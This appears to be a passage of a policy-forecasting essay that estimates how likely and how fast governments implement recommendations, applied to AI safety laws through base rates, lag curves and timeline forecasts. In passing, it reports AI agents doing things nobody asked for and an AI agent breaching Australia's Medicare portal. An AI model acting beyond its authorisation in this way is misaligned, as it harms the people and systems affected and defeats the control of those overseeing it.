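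The share of attempts that succeed within two years depends even more on which cases are counted. Three of the four surviving laws, or 75%, will have succeeded within two years once New York's and Illinois's take effect. But a fair two-year rate includes only attempts that began at least two years ago, which leaves six of the nine. Of those six, only the American order produced a duty in time, a rate of 17%, and that duty no longer exists. Counting SB 1047 and SB 53 as a single Californian effort that succeeded in 23 months raises the rate to 33%.

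The strict rule is a little harsh because it excludes all three successful state laws, whose clocks started in 2025. Legislatures may have become faster as AI has become more capable and the public more worried, but the three laws are weak evidence of this because they are versions of one policy. Counting them as a single success gives two surviving laws from seven attempts (29%), rather than four from nine (44%).

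The nine attempts are also the well-known ones, and including others could raise or lower the rate. American state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year and pass a small minority, which could lower the rate, although few of those bills concern frontier developers. China could raise it, having published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023 and brought a revised version into force that August. A better estimate would start from every expert recommendation to put binding duties on developers, including those that no legislator took up. Those are the hardest to find because there is little record of them beyond the reports they appeared in.

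## Turning the records into a forecast

Suppose a parliamentary committee recommends a new law that would make a large change. Based on the record of British select committees, the chance that the government will implement it, at least in part, is about 8% within two years and 14% within five. The record of law reform agencies gives chances of about 25% and 46%. Both forecasts use the same formula, and they differ because the forecaster has chosen different past cases as comparable.

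### The basic calculation

A forecast of this kind combines how often governments act with how quickly they act:

chance of implementation within *t* years = *p* × *F*(*t*)

Here *t* is the number of years since publication, and *p* is the share of comparable recommendations that governments ever implement. *F*(*t*) is the share of those implemented recommendations that are in place after *t* years, so it rises from zero towards one. If governments eventually implement 40 of 100 recommendations, and half of those 40 within three years, the chance of implementation within three years is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

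For the committee's law, *p* can come from Russell and Benton's sample, in which the government implemented 18 of 85 large changes, or 21%. The 95% range is roughly 14% to 31%, which allows for chance but not for clustering within reports. If clustering makes the 85 cases only as informative as half as many independent ones, the range widens to about 12% to 36%.

The same sample gives no lags, so *F* has to be assumed. A simple choice is an exponential lag, which means that a measure still on its way is as likely to arrive next year as it was in any earlier year:

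*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

*m* is the median lag, the time by which half of the eventual successes are in place. If *m* is three years, a value chosen only for illustration, *F* is 0.37 after two years and 0.69 after five. Multiplying these by 0.21 gives the 8% and 14% chances. The wider range for *p* gives a five-year chance of 8% to 24%.

The calculation also counts some of the delay twice. The 21% is the share implemented by the time Russell and Benton checked, so it already reflects some delay, as some recommendations were only about a year old. Multiplying it by *F* reduces it for delay again. If the recommendations were spread evenly between one and 13 years old and the three-year median is right, the government would eventually implement about 29% of large changes. The forecast would then be higher, at 11% after two years and 20% after five. The examples below use 21% because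 it is the published figure, but it is probably a little low for this class of recommendation.

### Replacing the assumed lag with a measured one

GAO has twice published figures that can be used to measure roughly how long implementation takes. GAO (2009) sorted 3,099 recommendations to the Department of Defense by the year it made them and counted how many the department had fully implemented. GAO's *Defense Management* (2019) did the same for 1,122 newer recommendations.

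| Age of the recommendations | Implemented by September 2009 | Implemented by September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 years | 5% | 21% |
| 2–3 years | 25% | 36% |
| 3–4 years | 43% | 43% |
| 4–5 years | 71% | 66% |
| 5–9 years | 82% | |

The share implemented levels off at about 82% in the 2009 count, which is a fair estimate of *p* for this department. The median lag is the age at which the share reaches half of that, or 41%. Linear interpolation between the midpoints of the age bands puts it at about 3.4 years. The 2018 count gives 3.2 years if the department eventually implements the same share. Each row covers different recommendations, so both estimates assume that the department treated each year's advice in much the same way.

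Using 3.4 years in the exponential formula hardly changes the forecast for the committee's law, which becomes 7% after two years and 13% after five. The shape of the curve matters more. The department did very little in the first two years and most of its work between the second and the fifth. Replacing the exponential curve with the 2009 curve gives a forecast of 4% after two years and 20% after five.

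However, a curve for audit recommendations may not predict well how long laws take. A department can usually act on an auditor's request by itself, but a law needs time in Parliament and can take much longer. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, described one Law Commission reform that was still outstanding ten years after the commission's report, although the home secretary had promised to introduce it "as soon as possible". The commission's 1996 proposals on corporate manslaughter did not lead to an Act until 2007. In Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post, the law reform commission's early reports generally took between six months and four years to implement, but later ones took longer.

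The rest of the example keeps the exponential lag and the three-year median because the exponential curve, unlike the Defense Department's, allows for such long waits. But a slow start would change some of the answers.

### Updating on the government's reply

The forecast should change when the government replies. But Russell and Benton's 84% figure for fully accepted recommendations covers changes of every size, so applying it directly to a large change would ignore what is known about large changes.

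We can combine both facts by using odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Across the whole sample, full acceptance raised the chance of implementation from 44% to 84%, so the odds rose from 0.79 to 5.25, a factor of about 6.7. A large change starts with a 21% chance of implementation, or odds of 0.27. Multiplying by 6.7 for full acceptance gives odds of about 1.8, or a 64% chance. The table repeats the calculation for each kind of reply.

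| Government's reply to a large change | Chance of ever being implemented | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| No reply yet | 21% | 14% |
| Fully accepted | 64% | 44% |
| Partly accepted | 32% | 22% |
| Neither accepted nor rejected | 14% | 10% |
| Partly rejected | 8% | 6% |
| Rejected | 2% | 1% |

This assumes that a reply is equally good evidence for large and small requests, which nobody has tested. The 64% figure is too low if ministers think harder before accepting a large change, and too high if they accept it in principle and leave the difficult decisions for later.

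A forecaster can handle other news the same way, but usually has to guess the factor. For example, an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated AI law, but ministers declined to pass one in April 2026. If the law counted as a large change, a forecaster using the table would have given it about a 2% chance. Raising that to 50% takes evidence about 50 times as likely to appear if the law is coming as if it isn't. That November, the government announced binding rules for early 2027, which may well be evidence that strong. It isn't conclusive, since British ministers also promised an AI bill in 2024 and have yet to introduce one.

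### Updating on silence

Silence is evidence too. Of 100 large changes, the model expects 21 to be implemented eventually, about eight of them within two years. If two years pass with no action, the recommendation must be one of the other 92, of which about 13 will still succeed. The eventual chance has fallen from 21% to about 14%. The general formula, for a wait of *s* years, is:

chance of ever being implemented, given no action after *s* years = *p* × (1 − *F*(*s*)) ÷ (1 − *p* × *F*(*s*))

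The chance that the law arrives in the following three years is even lower, about 7%. After five silent years, the chance that it ever arrives is 8%.

If governments start slowly, early inaction is weaker evidence that they will never act. With the Defense Department's 2009 curve, two years without action would lower the chance of eventual action only from 21% to 18%, because little would have happened by then anyway.

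Governments often accept a recommendation and then go silent, and the same formula covers this case. A fully accepted large change starts with a 64% chance of implementation, which falls to 53% after two years without action and to 36% after five.

These updates are reliable only if someone would have noticed the action. That is a safe assumption for a new law, which is public. If the action is a change to a department's internal procedures, finding no record of it should change the forecast much less.

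### Allowing for reversal

The chance that a measure has been implemented is higher than the chance that it is still in force. A third term accounts for the difference:

chance that the measure is in force after *t* years = *p* × *F*(*t*) × *S*(*t*)

*S*(*t*) is the share of measures implemented within *t* years that are still in force at that point. It depends on how long each measure has been exposed to reversal. With an exponential lag, a steady rate of loss and no restorations, it is:

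*S*(*t*) = λ × (*e*<sup>−ρ*t*</sup> − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>) ÷ ((λ − ρ) × *F*(*t*))

Here λ is the yearly rate at which eventual successes occur, which is 0.23 when the median time to success is three years. The yearly rate of loss is ρ, and *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The table uses a ρ of 0.08, the average net loss in the Solarium Commission's record on cybersecurity.

| Years since publication | *F* | *S* | Implemented by then | In force at that point |
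|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 8% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 14% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 19% | 11% |

The chance that the law has been implemented rises from 14% to 19% between the fifth and tenth years, but the chance that it is in force stays at about 11%, because the laws that stop being in force during that time roughly offset those newly implemented.

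Assuming a steady rate of loss is the weakest part of this calculation, because the Solarium losses came with a single change of president. A forecaster who knows when the next election is due can improve the estimate by applying the loss at that point. The chance that the law is in force at year five is 14% if the current government stays in office and reverses nothing. It is 11% if a hostile government is certain to take over at the end of year four and reverses 26% of the measures in place, which is the net loss in the Solarium record.

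### Small changes in the question

Even a sound forecast can address the wrong event, such as a law's passage instead of the start of its duties. Illinois passed its law on frontier AI developers in July 2026, but the first duties start on 1 January 2027. If the forecast's deadline is the end of 2026, the answer is yes for passage but no for duties, which start one day after the deadline.

The 21% includes laws that deliver only part of what the committee wanted. Across Russell and Benton's whole sample, about 57% of successes were full implementations. If large changes follow the same pattern, the chance of full implementation within five years is about 8%, compared with 14% when partial implementation is included.

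The largest difference is between asking about a named jurisdiction and asking about any jurisdiction. Suppose ten governments each receive the same recommendation, and each has a 14.4% chance of acting within five years (the 14% above before rounding). If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one acts is:

1 − (1 − 0.144)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 79%

At least one of the ten governments is likely to act, even though each one probably won't. The 14% figure is the relevant one for someone who needs protection in a particular country, while the higher figure is more useful for estimating when companies will first face a duty anywhere. However, 79% is too high, because governments do not decide independently.

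**Shared politics** is one reason, because a disaster, a change in public opinion or pressure from a powerful ally can affect many governments at once. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a favourable political climate, in which each government has a 50% chance of acting, and otherwise each has a 5.5% chance. Every government still has a 14.4% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten acts falls to about 55%. If all ten always make the same decision, it falls to 14.4%.

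A political event can also affect several measures in one country at once. Two bills carrying Law Commission recommendations, one on arbitration and one on criminal justice, fell when Britain's Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The arbitration bill returned after the election and became law in 2025.

Governments also copy each other, as Illinois did when it modelled much of its law on California's. If half of each government's 14.4% chance of acting comes from copying another government, its chance of acting on its own is 7.2%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 53%. Once one has acted, the forecast for the others should rise.

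### A test on GAO's AI recommendations

A single outcome says little about whether a probability was right, but a set such as GAO's 35 AI recommendations of December 2023 allows a rough test. The starting point is GAO's latest five-year rate for recommendations of every kind, 77%. If agencies finish a constant share of the remaining work each month and reach 77% after five years, they should have finished about 37% after 19 months:

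1 − 0.23<sup>19/60</sup> ≈ 37%

That forecast would mean 13 of the 35 recommendations being implemented. By July 2025 agencies had implemented four, or 11%. If the forecast rate were right and the 35 outcomes were independent, the chance of four or fewer would be less than one in 1,000. The outcomes were not independent, since 15 of the recommendations were essentially the same request about inventories of AI uses, but the forecast was still much too high.

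Much of the error probably comes from assuming a constant pace. If the AI recommendations had followed the Defense Department's two curves, between 6% and 22% would have been in place after 19 months, which is two to eight of the 35. Four is within that range. The department's record also shows that an early count can reveal little. In 2009, it had implemented only 5% of its newest recommendations but about 82% of those more than five years old.

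Some of the apparent delay may come from record-keeping. GAO requires its staff to update each recommendation by the end of September every year, so a count in July can miss almost a year of progress.

A constant pace also fits the later years poorly. An agency that finished 70% of recommendations after four years would reach 78% after five if it kept finishing the same share of what remained, but GAO's historical average rises only from 70% to 74%. The *p* × *F*(*t*) model would predict this slowdown, because some recommendations will never be implemented and they make up a growing share of those left.

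But a slow start does not fully explain the AI record. GAO had confirmed all four successes by July 2024, seven months after its report, and the total was the same a year later. That looks more like a few easy successes followed by a stall. Forecasts based on the Defense Department's record may also be too slow for civilian agencies. In 2018 the department had implemented 67% of GAO's recommendations from four years earlier, compared with 77% across the government.

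Politics may have lowered the share of the 35 recommendations that agencies will ever implement. The Department of Education was writing guidance to satisfy both President Biden's AI order and an older one, and the State Department planned to update its inventory under guidance linked to Biden's order. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and GAO notes that the White House budget office replaced its main AI guidance for agencies three months later. Another recommendation went to the US foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration was dismantling.

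The early count could reflect either a slow start or a low final share. With a three-year exponential lag, 11% after 19 months implies that agencies will eventually implement about 37% of the recommendations. The Defense Department's 2018 curve implies about 43%, and the agencies are ahead of the 2009 curve. A count in December 2026, three years after the report, would be more informative, because on either Defense curve 12 to 14 of the 35 recommendations should be in place by then. If an up-to-date count still shows about four, a slow start will no longer be a good explanation.

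### Choosing the comparison

Reference class forecasting starts from a class of past cases and then adjusts for the details of the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the approach in the 1970s as a remedy for overoptimistic plans. People who forecast a project by imagining its steps tend to overlook ways it could be delayed, but the record of similar projects includes those delays. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed the approach into a method for estimating the cost of large construction projects, and Britain's transport department adopted it in 2004.

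The approach suits government recommendations for the same reason. A committee's staff can usually describe a plausible route from their report to an Act of Parliament, but they are less likely to imagine that the minister might resign, an early election might be called or the bill might run out of time.

Its main weakness is that every case belongs to many classes. The logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that it affects every leading account of probability, not just those based on frequencies. The committee's proposed law, for example, could be classed as a large change, a request for legislation, a select committee recommendation or a proposal for law reform. The table shows the forecast for each class, with the same three-year exponential lag.

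| Reference class | *p* | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select committees, large changes | 21% | 8% | 14% |
| Select committees, legislation | 38% | 14% | 26% |
| Select committees, all measurable recommendations | 44% | 16% | 30% |
| Law Commission for England and Wales | about 67% | 25% | 46% |
| Law reform agencies in the Commonwealth | 68% | 25% | 47% |

The choice of class can more than triple the five-year forecast. Any plausible change to the median lag has a smaller effect. For example, cutting the lag from three years to one would raise the 14% forecast to only about 20%.

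The last two rows come from bodies that specialise in recommending changes to the law. The Law Commission puts its historical implementation rate at around two-thirds. The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, cites an assessment that found an average of 68.3% across 12 agencies. The assessment covered only agencies that published their results in online annual reports, and the others may have had lower rates.

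These agencies have advantages that a parliamentary committee usually lacks. The Law Commission agrees its programme of work with ministers, consults for years and often supplies a draft bill. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for it, also has a legal duty to report to Parliament on what happened to its recommendations, and the UK Government has published at least nine of these reports. Much of the Commission's work fixes technical faults in existing law, which no powerful group opposes. The 21% is a much better starting point for a committee that wants to impose costs on an industry against the government's wishes. If ministers had asked the Law Commission to design the same law, a figure nearer two-thirds would be reasonable.

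Many cases lie in between. A forecaster who weights the large changes at three-quarters and the Law Commission's record at one-quarter gets a *p* of about 33% and a five-year chance of 22%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and publishing them lets critics see exactly where they disagree.

Narrowing the class until it fits perfectly leaves too few cases for a reliable rate. If only three of the 85 large changes had concerned a new technology, and one had succeeded, the 33% success rate would be almost useless for forecasting.

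Forecasters can also choose a reference class because they like the rate it gives. An optimist can cite the Law Commission and a pessimist can cite Zegart's intelligence reforms, both with real data. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has complained that people use "outside view", Kahneman's term for reasoning from similar cases, for loose analogies that lack the statistical method's track record. Choosing the class before looking up its rate helps guard against this, as does forecasting with two or three defensible classes and reporting the range. For the committee's law, that range is 14% to nearly 50% within five years.

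## Whether past rates apply to AI safety measures

If a committee recommends a large change in AI policy in December 2026, the illustrative curve gives a 6% chance that the government will implement it by mid-2028 and a 20% chance by the end of 2040. The curve combines the 21% rate for large changes in Russell and Benton's sample with a three-year median lag. Some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human researchers before mid-2028, while others think full automation of work is about as likely to come after 2040 as before. The delay matters much more if the earlier forecasts are right. Governments may also treat AI differently from the subjects in the older records, which would make the curve wrong.

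### Policy lags and AI timelines

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has one of the shorter timelines. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so it is a suitable deadline for a law intended to slow it.

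Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement because the two dates refer to different events. Erdil puts the chance that AI will be more capable than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50%.

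The table sets these dates against the curve. The last column assumes that the government fully accepts the recommendation straight away.

| Deadline | What forecasters expect by then | Large change implemented | If fully accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely (AI Futures Project) | 4% | 13% |
| Mid-2028 | Same event, on the project's slowest simple extrapolation | 6% | 19% |
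| End of 2028 | AI better than any expert: about 20% (Erdil) or over 50% (Kokotajlo) | 8% | 24% |
| End of 2040 | Full automation about as likely as not (Erdil) | 20% | 62% |

On the short timelines, the measure would probably come too late even if ministers accepted it at once. If implementation starts as slowly as it did at the Defense Department in the 2009 count, the 6% falls to about 1%.

The model assumes that governments never implement 79% of large changes, so waiting longer cannot raise the chance above 21%. In the model, governments have made about 96% of the large changes they will ever make by the end of 2040, so another decade adds less than one percentage point. The 21% ceiling comes from past cases and may not hold in future ones. It would be about 29% after allowing for the short time governments had had to act on some of Russell and Benton's recommendations, and a disaster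 or a second report can give an old idea another chance.

Faster implementation would help mainly in the short term. Halving the median lag to 18 months would raise the chance of implementation by mid-2028 from 6% to 11%, but the chance by 2040 only from 20% to 21%. Doubling the share of large changes that governments eventually implement would double the chance at both dates.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that AI's effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, governments have more time to deal with lost jobs or careless use in hospitals than one would expect from capability forecasts. They have less extra time to deal with harms that do not depend on anyone adopting AI. For example, the agent that breached Australia's Medicare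 portal did not depend on the health system reorganising. Parliaments and regulators are also slow to change, so new rules could take as long to arrive as the effects they address. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to reform institutions. They also want to put more effort into resilience, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

The timelines can also change faster than governments act. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts in which the speed-up in AI progress they now infer had less than a 4% chance, even in the most aggressive version. Their new estimate relies heavily on one report about Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and may change again before a committee receives its first reply from government.

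### Reasons to expect faster action

Early advice on nanotechnology concerned harms nobody had seen, whereas AI has already caused public incidents. In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) described OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. After a disaster, governments sometimes adopt reforms they had resisted for decades. Australia's plans for AI law became stricter after the Medicare breach.

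But Parekh's main point was that governments had mostly debated, drafted and waited. The Medicare breach did little direct damage, while the September 11 attacks killed thousands of people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts when AI might cause a disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, so a planner cannot count on a disaster to speed up the law within five years.

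AI safety also gets more attention than most subjects of committee reports. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

In *Fresh Frier's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Fresh Frier (2026) gives about a 70% chance that governments will act in time over the next three years to avoid most short-term risks. This estimate is based partly on public support. On the curve, a single large change has about an 11% chance in that time. Moving from 11% to 70% takes evidence about 20 times as likely to appear if action is coming as if it isn't. Part of the gap exists because many different measures could count as action, though they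 would also have to work. Fresh Frier concedes that AI safety policies are popular but have very low salience, meaning that few voters think about them much. Politicians can safely ignore a popular policy if it doesn't affect how people vote.

US legislators also have drafts to work from, having introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers of Congress by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after Stan's article, Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) reported that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. Having a draft ready probably shortens the delay in implementing advice more than it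 raises the chance of a vote.

Many governments are considering AI rules at once, which makes it more likely that at least one acts. California, New York and Illinois all signed laws on frontier AI within ten months. But a single national law could override several of these at once. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and the Senate draft would override them too. If Congress passed a weak law with such a clause, the states' quick action would have provided little lasting protection.

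### Reasons to expect slower action

The measures that would do most to restrain frontier AI are large changes, which the British government implemented about a third as often as small ones. In the United States, they also face opposition from the president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump still opposed regulation and that Congress was far from a consensus. But a measure that is a large change from current policy could become a smaller one if policy shifts. According to a December instalment of *AI* by Parekh (2026), Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. To pass a law, they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

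Industry opposition helped defeat California's SB 1047, and a licence or a pause would cost companies far more than that bill would have. But the industry is now divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. Parekh reports that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. A divided industry should be easier to regulate, although a company that helps write the rules may write them to suit itself. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

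That rivalry has no close parallel in the older records. Ministers may fear that limiting AI development would give a foreign army an advantage, a concern that did not apply to a British rule on nanoparticle waste. Lifland and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Limits would have this effect only while Chinese developers depend on American progress. A treaty would avoid the problem, and according to Patel, both Erdil and Kokotajlo thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a treaty.

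AI rules also go out of date quickly. EU legislators had to add rules on general-purpose models halfway through writing the AI Act. The UN's scientific panel on AI said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well but may miss their chance to prevent harm if they wait until it is conclusive, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Legislators can partly avoid these problems by passing broad duties and letting a regulator update the details, as New York did. But this adds a second wait while the regulator writes the rules, as happened with CISA's rules on reporting cyberattacks.

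Nobody has measured how much any of these factors changes the odds. The reasons to expect fast action are most convincing for a modest duty on developers, adopted in at least one of many places. They are much less convincing for a large restriction adopted by one particular national government, and for that 21% still looks like a reasonable starting point.

### Published forecasts of AI policy

Forecasting sites have asked about AI policy for several years, and their answers vary widely. Forecasters predicted almost no action by the deadlines that have passed, and they appear to have been right. Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* had a community forecast of 5% for a bill before 2026, though from only four people. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* set a stricter test,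 requiring the bill to regulate AI explicitly and become law. With 19 days left, RAND's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 1%. Congress was still far from agreement the following September.

Forecasts with later deadlines or looser wording are higher. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) records a 35% forecast that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. The page's own question resolved "no", so the forecast was not above 35% on 29 August 2025.

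On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* asked whether a new law or order would impose an AI safety requirement on private companies in 2026. Two other Manifold pages, *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* and *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, give prices for particular kinds of measure. A Metaculus question by sandman (2025), *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, covers outside testing.

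| Question | Forecast date | Probability | Curve for a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety checks before 20 January 2029 (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 35% | 12% |
| New federal safety requirement in 2026 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 26% | 3% |
| Congress limits models above a certain size before 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | October 2025 | 13% | 5% |
| US licence for frontier models by 2028 (Manifold) | April 2025 | 50% | 10% |
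| US regulator modelled on the FDA by the end of 2027 (Manifold) | April 2025 | 16% | 10% |
| A frontier model released in 2029 without outside evaluation (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 60% | |

All six were still open in early December 2026. The last column counts time from the day of the forecast. This is harsh on the forecasters, because some of the proposals were already in circulation.

Much of the gap in the first two rows comes from executive orders, which a president can sign without Congress. The 50% for licensing is harder to defend, because even the 35% rate for medium changes would give only about 16% by the start of 2028. Small markets can also be badly wrong without anyone correcting them. The Manifold market on a new safety requirement stood at 37% in January 2026, when it had about three traders, and had fallen to 26% by May, when it had 34.

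The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is a better comparison because it drew on a standing panel of AI experts. The institute asked them when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The curve gives an estimate for a similar question if each of the three has the same independent chance of making one large change.

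| By the end of | Median expert | Curve for any of three governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| 2030 | 50% | 36% |
| 2034 | 75% | 45% |

The experts' forecasts and the curve agree for 2028 and then separate, because the curve can never exceed 51% for three governments. A single recommendation becomes less likely to be implemented as ministers move on, whereas each new model gives a government another occasion to step in. Restricting a release may also need only one decision under an existing power, such as those the EU gained in August 2026. The experts therefore have good reason to forecast above the curve in later years, though the exact match for 2028 is probably luck.

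On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as a success because the company had already released the models. It would have counted if the only criterion had been whether a government restricted a frontier model that summer.

Few of these forecasts explain which past cases the forecasters considered. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a better approach, a workshop whose six professional forecasters and five policy experts received data on comparable past cases. The workshop was about whether the US government would lead an advanced AI project, but the same method would suit questions about safety law.

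### Which measures are likely to come first

In the records, governments were more likely to implement a recommendation if it asked for a small change, took little power from the people who had to approve it, and needed few others to cooperate. The next table ranks five AI safety measures on those features. Each measure's starting chance is the British sample's implementation rate for small (61%), medium (35%) or large (21%) changes, though matching these rates to AI measures is a judgement.

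| Measure | What it requires | Starting chance of ever being implemented | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish their safety plans | 35–61% | In force in California |
| Incident reporting | Developers report, and an office receives the reports | 35–61% | In force in California |
| Audits | Qualified auditors and standards to audit against | About 35% | Illinois, from 2028 |
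| Licensing | A regulator able to refuse a release | 21–35% | None among the laws on frontier AI |
| Negotiated pause | Agreement and checking between rival states | Below 21% | None |

Disclosure and incident reporting rank almost equally because the same state laws contain both. Disclosure ranks slightly higher because a developer can publish a document without waiting for anyone, while an incident report is of little use until an office can read it. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, had a similar order in October 2025, giving restrictions on deepfakes of real people a 43% chance of passing Congress, more liability for AI harms 23%, and limits on large models 13%.

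A negotiated pause ranks last because one refusal can prevent it. If two governments each had an independent 21% chance of agreeing, both would agree about 4% of the time. The true figure should be higher because each government has more reason to pause if the other does, but it would also have to account for the work of checking that neither side was cheating.

The ranking applies to new laws. A government that already has the power to restrict a model can skip the slower steps and use that power within days, as the June export controls suggest.

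Developers can also adopt some of these measures without government action, such as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and hiring outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI said it would stop training its frontier models on the live internet, according to press reports collected by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Parekh reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit internally. A company can pause its own work too, but it cannot make its competitors pause theirs.

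Voluntary measures are easy to drop, and they may also delay government action. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected late government action because companies' restraint would take its place. Others expected earlier action because they read Anthropic's decision to withhold a model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. By the end of 2025, voluntary DNA screening had still not led to a federal law covering every seller.

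### What advisers and planners can do with this

Someone planning for 2028 should assume that any given major recommendation made now will probably not be in force by then, and ask what else would reduce the risk. Jurkovic (2026) takes this reasoning furthest in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. He thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 and advises people in AI safety policy to work only on what could produce results within 6 to 12 months, which means persuading AI companies or lobbying California for a pause or a strict limit on the pace of AI development. Jurkovic would lobby Washington only after an incident about ten times as serious as the 2026 one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

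The records support part of this advice. California's SB 53 took effect within months of the expert report, and companies can move even faster. But a pause is a much larger request than SB 53, which is mainly about disclosure, so the law's speed is a poor guide to how quickly a pause could happen. People who find Erdil's timeline more plausible would also lose a lot by giving up on slower work, because on the curve, about 70% of the large changes that governments ever implement come more than 18 months after the advice.

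Drafting early can be worthwhile on both timelines, even though most advice is shelved. Suppose a disaster makes a legislature willing to act for one year, and a bill takes eight months to write and six to pass. Advisers who start writing after the disaster would finish two months too late, while those with a finished draft would have six months to spare. The old proposals for a director of national intelligence proved useful in this way after the September 11 attacks.

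The think tank IFP has proposed 23 measures of this preparatory kind for automated AI research. They include a law on incident reporting and whistleblowers, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would advise officials and companies. Several are small enough to pass without a crisis. Some would also make a later response quicker, because an agency that already has expert staff can act sooner than one that has to hire them.

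An old draft bill can also do harm if legislators use it after an accident it does not fit. Advisers can reduce this risk by separating the parts that go out of date slowly, such as who must report and to which office, from those that go out of date quickly, such as the definition of a frontier model. At the current pace of change, the quickly dated parts need revising every few months.

Advisers may also be tempted to split one large request into several small ones, since small requests succeed far more often. This helps if each part reduces some risk on its own or makes the next part easier. For example, incident reports might make it easier to set up a licensing body later. But if the government adopts the easy parts and leaves out the most important one, the implementation rate can be high while safety improves very little.
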